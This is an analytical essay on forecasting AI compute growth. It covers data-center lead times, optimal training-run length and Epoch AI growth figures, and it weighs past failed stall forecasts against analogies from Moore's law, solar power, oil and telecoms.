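A developer that orders its next system before the last one has earned anything can have several under construction at once. Longer lead times then delay each delivery, but the delays do not accumulate from one system to the next, so the trillion-dollar date is 2032 instead of 2035.

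OpenAI appears to be building this way. It and its partners started on more sites for Stargate, its data-center program, without waiting for returns from the first site, at Abilene. Epoch AI's June 2026 dataset shows Abilene about half finished in May and lists seven other Stargate sites where no chips were running yet. OpenAI and its partners could still cancel later phases if revenue disappoints, so they have kept some of the benefits of waiting.

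The starting rate also matters. Edelman and Ho inferred the factor of 2.2 from OpenAI's spending, which has since grown about threefold a year. If the formula used three instead, with the same extra year per tenfold increase, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of compute in late 2032.

### How quickly builders finish

Edelman and Ho raise several doubts themselves. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Governments could pay to speed up construction, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Better benchmarks may also let investors judge a model's commercial value before its release. Edelman and Ho think lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, although the rest of their post uses about a year. By the formula above, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in early 2034 if lead times grow by 8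 months per tenfold increase, and in mid-2032 if they grow by 4.

Builders have been fast since then. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. In Epoch AI's dataset, Colossus 2 went from no running chips in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by October and 560,000 by April 2026. Epoch AI expected it to have 1.1 million in July.

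The expected date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana also seems to have moved earlier. Edelman and Ho expected it in late 2029 or 2030, implying a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents running at the start of 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages, and Epoch AI warns that data centers are more likely to finish late than early.

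These construction times are consistent with the table's lead time of 2 to 3 years for a very large data center, because they leave out planning and the time needed to train and release a model. Epoch AI also dates each milestone to the earliest date it expects a site to have reached it, which makes construction look faster. The lead times for data centers therefore look about right or a little too long. The longest lead time, for new chip factories, has been tested less, though the memory shortage suggests it is realistic.

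### How long a run can last

Developers face a similar question about waiting when they decide how long to train a model. Suppose a run has to end by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more time but commits it to older chips and algorithms. If better algorithms and hardware make each dollar g times as effective every year, the value of a run that lasts L years is proportional to:

L ÷ g^L

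This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold, so g is about 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's nine-month limit, which it expects developers to reach around 2027, comes from this calculation.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year. It finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. Part of that growth came from runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. The compute that the same chips could have supplied in a one-year run has therefore grown more slowly, by 3.2-fold a year. The two trend lines meet in March 2029, when a typical frontier run would last a full year. The analysis gives two 90% intervals for this date, 2028 to 2030 and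 2026 to 2036, so it is only a rough guide. If developers were willing to train for three years, the lines would meet in 2031.

Once runs stop getting longer, training compute grows more slowly unless developers add chips faster, even if no one has run short of anything.

The limit on run length also loosens when progress elsewhere slows, because a developer then loses less by committing early. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best run length would rise from 8.6 months to 12.

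The formula may not describe developers' behavior well. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* concludes that two of the model's assumptions are false. It finds that past training runs stayed within all but the shortest of the model's upper bounds, but that the data do not support the model's account of how researchers behave. A limit of about a year plausibly describes what developers have done so far, but the exact optimum is less reliable.

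### What has grown, and how fast

Epoch AI has measured the growth of several quantities since Edelman and Ho made their argument.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity sold worldwide per quarter | 2023 | about 6 |
| The same | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3 (90% interval 2.7–4.1) |
| The same | since 2024 | about 2.5 |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | about 3 |
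| Capacity of the largest data center | August 2024 to mid-2026 | 3.3 (rough range 2.3–5.1) |
| OpenAI's computing speed | 2024 and 2025 | about 4 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | about 5 (90% interval 4–6) |

The two OpenAI figures differ partly because one measures spending and the other computing speed. Edelman and Ho compared spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 with $13 billion a year later. At a price-performance gain of 1.35-fold, that would buy about three times as much speed. Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI's speed from the power its data centers could draw, which tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and from the chips it was likely to be using. That gave growth of 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. The estimate for the end of 2025 has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents,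 so the apparent acceleration may not be real. Still, there is no sign that OpenAI's growth slowed before 2026.

The pace may be slowing now. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI has 12 gigawatts of power at the end of 2027, in line with OpenAI's own forecast, that power will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold.

The world's stock of compute grew faster in 2025 than sales have grown since 2024, but the two rates should converge. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million of them were new. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, another 33 million would arrive in 2026, and the stock would grow 2.7-fold that year and 2.6-fold in 2027. Forecasts that assume the stock will keep tripling are therefore slightly too high unless sales growth speeds up.

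### A record that stands still

The record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take the record in July 2026 and found no site likely to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. At the previous rate, the record would have risen about 4.5-fold between July 2026 and October 2027.

Growth has continued even though the record for the largest data center has not risen. Colossus 2 was ahead of the trend, and Epoch AI expected three other sites to reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026: Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Abilene and QTS's Cedar Rapids. In March, the largest data center in the world had 690,000. Several companies are catching up with the leader, and a developer that can train across several sites may gain more from these additional large sites than from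 a slightly larger single one.

Epoch AI expects the record to return to trend around the end of 2027, when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion should each pass 3.5 million. Hyperion would then be about four months behind the trend line. That is well within the uncertainty, because Epoch AI's dates for record-holding sites can be wrong by three months and its capacity estimates by a factor of 1.3. If both sites opened a year late, the record would have grown only about 1.7-fold a year since mid-2026. That would be much better evidence that construction times had begun to slow growth.

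### Slowdown, surge or pause?

2023 is a misleading starting point for judging the fall in chip sales growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. In the Epoch AI data behind the earlier estimate, Nvidia's sales barely grew during 2022, from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. By the fourth quarter of 2023, after ChatGPT's release and the arrival of the H100, they had reached 450,000. Sales grew almost sixfold in that one year, but only 3.4-fold a year when measured from the second quarter of 2022.

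The 3.3-fold estimate is higher than the latest figure of 2.5-fold because it covers this surge as well as the two years after it. Epoch AI published the two estimates in January and October 2026. Most of the difference comes from leaving out 2022 and 2023 in the later estimate, so the two figures do not show that growth slowed between those months.

It is harder to tell whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it has, but the change is not statistically significant. Nvidia was also between chip generations and had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Buyers who expect a better chip soon may postpone orders, and each new generation raises the computing speed sold even if the number of chips stays the same.

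Later figures show how uneven growth can be. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the combined speed of the chips shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of them were powerful models. That is a tenth of the computing speed the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

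Measured growth also depends on the unit. Capacity in H100-equivalents, which measure peak speed, grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips have evidently improved more at running agents than in peak speed, so companies' capacity to serve customers may be growing much faster than their capacity in H100-equivalents.

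The present evidence suggests that world chip sales have returned from a surge to fast, fairly steady growth. If the recent weakness was a pause between chip generations, growth should rise above 2.5-fold as Rubin sales appear in late 2026 and 2027. If growth stays below that level for several quarters afterward, a real slowdown will be the better explanation.

Some developers paused training in 2026 because of safety concerns. A short pause has little effect on chip sales or data-center capacity, and a developer can use the idle chips to serve customers. But the pause delays the next large training run. If training compute is growing fourfold a year, a two-month delay leaves the latest run about a fifth below trend. Few developers disclose their training compute, so an outside analyst could easily mistake this gap for a shortage of chips or money.

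A long pause would eventually affect chip orders as well, because investors wait longer to see what a finished model earns if the company holds it back. In Edelman and Ho's argument, this delay has the same effect as slow construction, even if every data center opens on time.

### From slower compute to slower progress

METR, which tests AI agents, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly.

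In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute for both purposes slows together, progress slows in proportion:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

Growth here means the number of doublings per year, so a fall from fourfold annual growth (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling) would halve it. Time horizons would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

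The formula has no lag, although Whitfill and colleagues note that there must be some delay because training takes time. They estimate that algorithmic progress gets halfway to its new rate within months of a change in compute growth. A slowdown in compute growth that began in early 2028 would therefore probably show in new models by 2029.

If the total stock of chips grew more slowly, developers could delay the effect on training by moving chips over from experiments. Edelman and Ho estimated in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years. But running fewer experiments would later slow progress in algorithms.

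The further away a milestone is when compute growth slows, the longer it is delayed. If time horizons take twice as long to double from 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, and one due in 2032 arrives in 2036. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

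Edelman and Ho's slower path gives a milder result at first. Under the formula for lead times, growth in OpenAI's computing speed slows from about threefold a year to twofold by late 2029. The time horizon would then double every 11 months.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Within each family, time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown would delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

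Compute may limit research less than the model assumes. In a variant that also includes research staff, whose numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly, but AI agents could make the effective research workforce grow faster. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month. If agents made the effective workforce grow fourfold a year, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold would slow progress by only about 15% in the same variant. However, the agents also need compute, which would leave less for the experiments they are supposed to speed up.

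## What the earlier failures do and do not show

The quickest reply to a compute-wall argument is that people have forecast a stall in AI compute before and were wrong, so they will be wrong again. The reply depends on four premises:

1. Earlier forecasts of a stall failed.
2. There were enough of them, made independently, to show that such forecasts are unreliable.
3. The forecasts for 2030 use the same kind of reasoning.
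4. If a forecast of a slowdown is unreliable, growth will probably continue.

The last premise is the weakest, and people who argue this way rarely state it. Even if the arguments for a 2030 limit are as unreliable as the earlier forecasts, that doesn't show that AI compute will not reach a limit by then.

### A small and connected sample

The seven forecasts scored earlier are a small sample, and six of them depend on OpenAI's trend or on Carey's treatment of it. One of the six, the 2019 forum post *On AI and Compute*, took Carey's estimate of how long companies could keep up with the trend, subtracted the time since AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that the trend had about 2.5 years left. For lack of data, it assumed that compute had stayed on the trend since 2017, but growth had already slowed. An error in OpenAI's figures could affect all six forecasts, so they are closer to one or two independent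 attempts.

People who cite failed forecasts choose which ones to cite. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses people who dismiss worries about AI because an earlier panic over coffee came to nothing. The coffee case shows only that some worries are groundless, and an opponent can answer with tobacco or leaded gasoline, which people worried about too little. To draw a lesson from past cases, a critic has to show which kind of mistake is more common. For AI compute, a fair count would include failed forecasts of growth as well as failed forecasts of a stall.

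Growth in AI compute did not stall as forecast, but it slowed markedly, from about elevenfold a year to about fourfold. This record is therefore poor evidence that the present rate will last.

### A failed forecast from physics

Most of the early forecasts relied on budgets, but a forecast based on physical limits is not necessarily safer. The magazine Asterisk published one in 2023 that failed within about two years. The speed at which ordinary memory chips pass data to a processor had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while peak computing speed had grown 90,000-fold. A model that took six months to train already spent about two and a half of those months moving data. If developers accepted at most twice that delay, and memory kept improving at the same pace, compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would put GPT-5's arrival around 2040.

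Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Asterisk's pessimistic case failed because it treated the kind of memory and the amount of data moved per operation as nearly fixed. The article also described ways around the bottleneck, including stacked high-bandwidth memory and FlashAttention, a method that reads from memory less often. It calculated that if such methods eased the bottleneck tenfold, compute could grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2030. Only the pessimistic case failed, but it shows that a forecast based on a measured physical quantity can still be wrong if it ignores substitutes.

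The newer arguments about memory instead concern how many memory stacks factories can produce by a given year. A better training method would not increase that number, but it could reduce how many stacks developers need, so the failure in 2023 is relevant to the new arguments but does not refute them.

### How far the record should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose a marked slowdown means that by 2030 the largest training run is growing less than twofold a year. Someone who ignored all arguments from limits might give this a probability of 30%. AI compute has had one marked slowdown in the 14 years since AlexNet, and at a constant rate that implies a chance of about 25% in any four-year period. Someone who trusted the arguments might say 60%. A person who gives equal weight to both views starts at:

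0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%

Now suppose that an unsound method produces a failed forecast nine times in ten. A method that finds real limits but is bad at dates will also fail often, perhaps six times in ten. After one failure, the probability that the method is unsound rises from 50% to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The probability of a slowdown is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60%, or 42%, which is three percentage points lower than before the one failed forecast. The table shows the probability under other assumptions.

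| Chance of failure if the method is unsound | Chance of failure if only its dates are bad | Slowdown by 2030, after one failure | After three independent failures | After seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| 90% | 60% | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| 90% | 30% | 38% | 31% | 30% |

Failed forecasts cannot lower the probability below 30%, however many there are, because discrediting a method only returns people to what they would have believed without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a pundit who wrongly predicts that Fidel Castro will die immediately. The sensible response is to go back to the actuarial table.

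The probability depends more on the assumed 30% than on the number of failures. With the middle row's other assumptions unchanged, changing the 30% to 10% gives a probability of 21% after three failures, and changing it to 50% gives 52%.

If a sound method succeeds four times in ten and an unsound one only once in ten, one success outweighs three failures and brings the probability back to 46%. But a critic can fairly reply that the forecasters' main success should count for less than this, because even a bad method would have predicted the end of tenfold annual growth.

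How much credibility a forecaster loses also depends on how confident the forecast was. An example from Astral Codex Ten compares two theories that start out equally likely. In one, each new weapon the United States gives Ukraine carries a 2% risk of a Russian nuclear strike, and in the other the risk is zero. After three weapons without a strike, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. A forecaster who had put the risk at 90% each time would have lost almost all credibility. Carey gave a range of 3.5 to 10 years and called it an upper bound, so he stood to lose little credibility. Garfinkel, who expected progress to slow "pretty soon", stood to lose more.

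The same post distinguishes dangers that grow as a process continues from those that do not. A drug becomes toxic at some dose, so surviving 500 milligrams is little evidence that 1,000 is safe. By contrast, a dictatorship does not become more likely with each election. AI compute is closer to the drug, because each tenfold increase in cost leaves less room for further increases, and Nesov's forecast leaves far less room than Carey's did. Companies paid for the earlier increases, which shows that they were willing to spend but not that they can pay for the next two.

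### Brockman's forecast to Congress

On 26 June 2018, six weeks after OpenAI published its trend, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described it to a congressional hearing. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he said OpenAI expected compute to keep doubling every three and a half months "for the next five years", using only proven hardware. He compared the growth so far to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and said that in five more years it would reach 100 million years. That is a further 125,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings.

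Carey called this "a bold prediction" two weeks later. If the trend had continued for five more years, the largest training runs would have exceeded his ceiling for any company.

Brockman's forecast was much too high. GPT-4, released three months before the five years ended, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by OpenAI's figure, so growth fell short of the forecast by a factor of 1,000. OpenAI's fitted trend line ran well below AlphaGo Zero, and growth measured from that line fell short by a factor of about 80. A forecast of no growth would have been too low by a factor of 125 measured from AlphaGo Zero and about 1,500 measured from the trend line. Brockman's forecast was therefore further off than a no-growth forecast if growth is measured from AlphaGo Zero, but closer if it is measured from the trend line.

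In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he also predicted that the trend would continue, but he made a weaker claim too, which came true, that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". He based his optimism on hardware, including more than 45 startups that were building AI computers, and did not discuss who would pay for exponentially larger runs. Unlike the stall forecasters, who underestimated what followed, he overestimated the rate of growth.

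Brockman now stresses supply, saying in June 2026 that there won't be enough compute in the world to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. OpenAI has an interest in persuading investors of this, but the statement fits the evidence on memory chip and chip packaging supply.

### Moore's law and clock speeds

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Moore's graph had only four real data points. Moore himself thought extrapolating ten years ahead was a stretch, yet a version of the trend still held 50 years later.

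Engineers and journalists have announced the end of Moore's law many times. *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) reports that Robert Colwell of DARPA, the US defense research agency, named 2020 as the earliest date for its end and said he could be persuaded of 2022. MacDailyNews' *Moore's law is dead* (2016) quotes an obituary from the technology site Ars Technica, which said the law had ended after 51 years and a long decline.

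Whether these forecasts were right depends on how Moore's law is defined. Asterisk reported in 2023 that the number of transistors per chip was still doubling about every two years, so by that measure it was premature to declare the law dead. But Moore's original version concerned chips with the lowest cost per transistor, and that cost stopped falling in 2011, five years before the declaration.

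Moore's law had also slowed. Doubling every year gives 1,000-fold growth in a decade, and doubling every two years gives 32-fold. The Conversation's *Moore's law is 50 years old but will it continue* reports that in 2015 Intel's chief executive put the interval closer to two and a half years, which gives 16-fold. Chips kept improving throughout, much as the largest training runs kept growing after 2018.

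Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, did reach a limit. For decades, smaller transistors used less power, so chipmakers could run them faster without overheating the chip. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s, according to Akarinohon's *Moore's law*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Asterisk reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004, so anyone who predicted then that they would keep rising was wrong.

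But a faster clock was only one way to get more computation. Chipmakers put more processing cores on each chip, and peak computing speed kept rising even though clock speeds did not. The extra cores helped with tasks that can be split among them, including neural networks, but helped much less with programs that have to run one step at a time. So the effect of the clock limit depended on whether buyers had another way to get the computation they needed.

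Aircraft speed had no such substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how propellers gave way to turbojets and then ramjets, each with its own limit. The speed record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, partly because no one had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

### Solar power, oil and telecoms

Solar power is the favorite example of people who distrust forecasts of a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten cites a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with the forecasts in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. The report repeatedly predicted that installations would level off, but they kept growing. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them, which made further growth more affordable.

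In 2019, one reader of *On AI and Compute* similarly argued that if buyers would pay for huge numbers of processors, manufacturers would build more factories, and experience would lower the cost of each chip. Demand did lead manufacturers to expand factories and packaging plants, but computation has not become cheaper fast enough to keep developers' bills from rising.

Both sides can cite the history of oil forecasts. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak by about 1970 and world production by about 2000. US production did peak in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades, because the stock of oil worth extracting was limited. Higher prices and hydraulic fracturing later let companies extract oil that had been unprofitable, and US production passed its old record in 2018. World production has kept growing since 2000.

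The telecom boom ended without any shortage of a physical input. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and call the market forecasts of the time "highly inaccurate". The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006) reports that the industry's investment in fixed assets rose from the mid-1990s to a peak in 2000. A Richmond Fed article cites an estimate that one group of telecom companies made $140 billion in capital investments between 1998 and 2002.

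Steve Cox, who headed North Carolina's telecom industry association, told the Richmond Fed that industry officials had claimed the internet was doubling every 90 days, and that capital was readily available. That rate is about 16-fold growth a year. From 1995 to 2000, sales of telecom companies based in the Richmond Fed's region rose from $18.9 billion to $29.7 billion, or less than 10% a year. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us* attributes the surge in communications investment in 2000 to overly optimistic expectations of profit. Once investors saw that revenue would not justify the networks, they stopped funding them.

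### Choosing the comparison chooses the answer

Each of these cases resembles AI compute in some way, and each leads to a different forecast.

| If AI compute follows | Then by 2030 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Growth is slower but continues | A chip factory's cost doubled about every four years; AI capex has nearly doubled in one |
| Clock speeds | One measure stops rising and developers improve another | Physical limits on the largest run are probably still beyond 2030 |
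| Solar power | Growth outlasts the forecasts of a plateau | Computation gets cheaper much more slowly than compute grows |
| US oil | Output falls, and recovers only after a new method appears | Making chips does not use up a finite stock, though training on human text may |
| Telecoms | Investment falls sharply | Leading AI developers' revenue is growing many times faster |

Someone who compares AI compute with solar power might start with a 10% chance of a marked slowdown by 2030, while someone who compares it with telecoms might start with 50%. After three failed stall forecasts, these become the 21% and 52% calculated above. The two people can agree on the whole record of AI forecasts and still disagree about the chance of a slowdown, mostly because they chose different comparisons before looking at that record.

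The cases are more useful for identifying what to check. The telecoms case suggests comparing revenue with spending, and the clock-speed case suggests looking for substitutes. The solar case suggests checking whether growth lowers the cost of further growth, and the oil case suggests checking whether higher prices increase the usable supply of a resource. A forecaster can check these things for AI directly, without deciding which industry AI most resembles.

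### Two maxims without a date

People who expect a limit on AI compute can cite the maxim, usually credited to the economist Herbert Stein, that what cannot go on forever will stop. TechCentral reports that Moore applied it to his own law, saying, "No exponential like this goes on forever." People who doubt the limit can reply that trends usually continue after others have declared them over.

Stein's maxim is true of AI compute, because fourfold annual growth would eventually require more money than the world has. But it sets only a latest possible date. Adding a limit to the growth curve does not help much, because the limit hardly shows in early data. In the standard S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached:

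growth rate = early growth rate × (1 − level ÷ ceiling)

Suppose compute starts out growing fourfold a year and is now at 5% of its ceiling. It grew 3.85-fold over the past year, and current estimates are too imprecise to distinguish that from fourfold. Over the next four years, it grows 3.5-fold, then 2.6-fold, then 1.7-fold and finally 1.2-fold. Past growth would look nearly the same if the ceiling were a thousand times higher.

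Astral Codex Ten defends the opposite maxim with several forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but they kept falling. In early 2026, a Wharton team fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted slower progress than the next model showed.

For a process that no one understands, the post recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its usual mathematical form:

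chance that the trend ends within t years = t ÷ (age of the trend + t)

The post dates the start of the current era of AI scaling to 2019, which makes the era seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years. The same formula gives a 90% range of about four months to 133 years for the time remaining, so it is of little use for predicting when the era will end.

The result also depends on when the trend began. For growth in training compute, the formula gives a 20% chance of a change between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 if the trend dates from 2010, 33% if it dates from the slowdown of 2018, and 40% if it dates from 2020. The 30% used in the Bayesian example falls within this range.

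Lindy's law would have done badly in 2018. OpenAI's trend was then six years old, so the formula would have given Brockman a 6 in 11 chance of being right about the next five years. Carey did much better by asking what the runs would cost. Astral Codex Ten likewise says that the best way to predict a trend is to understand what produces it, and that Lindy's law is only for cases of real ignorance. Analysts can measure the spending, chip output and construction times behind AI compute, so it is not such a case. Anyone who rejects a forecast based on those measurements needs to find a mistake in it.

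### What the record supports

The earlier failures justify wider ranges of dates. OpenAI's trend had already stopped holding by the time Carey wrote, and he had allowed for an early end without saying how likely it was. A forecast of a limit in 2030 should assign some probability to a slowdown that has already begun and some to one well after 2030, since a tenfold error in Nesov's spending ceiling alone moves his date by almost three years.

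It also justifies distrust of ceilings based on past budgets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing costs in 2017 at roughly $30 million. A forecaster who had allowed for a hundredfold increase would have set the ceiling at $3 billion, which OpenAI passed by 2024. Much of the later money came from customers and investors who had not yet seen a useful product in 2017, so forecasters could not have inferred it from earlier budgets. But this does not imply that a present ceiling is equally far off. Another increase by the same factor as the one since 2017 would take OpenAI's yearly bill from $50 billion to about $85 trillion, nearly three times US GDP.

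Finally, forecasters should predict the growth rate and the level of compute separately, because a mistake about the rate may affect only the date at which compute reaches a given level. Carey's middle estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years was 7 million petaflop/s-days, and he calculated that the largest training run would reach this within 3.5 years on OpenAI's trend. Compute fell far behind the trend, but Grok 4 came close after seven years, at 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

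*On AI and Compute* made two separate forecasts. It predicted that compute would keep growing at the rate OpenAI had reported for about 2.5 more years, and that a training run would reach roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed that level after four years. The post overestimated the price, putting such a run at about $700 million in late 2019, at least seven times what GPT-4 cost.

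The same distinction applies to forecasts for 2030. At fourfold annual growth, Epoch AI's projected run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would arrive in late 2029. It would arrive in early 2031 if growth fell to twofold in mid-2028, and in early 2032 if growth fell in mid-2027. In either case, a forecaster who predicted that growth would halve before 2030 would be right, but the run would be delayed by no more than about two and a half years.
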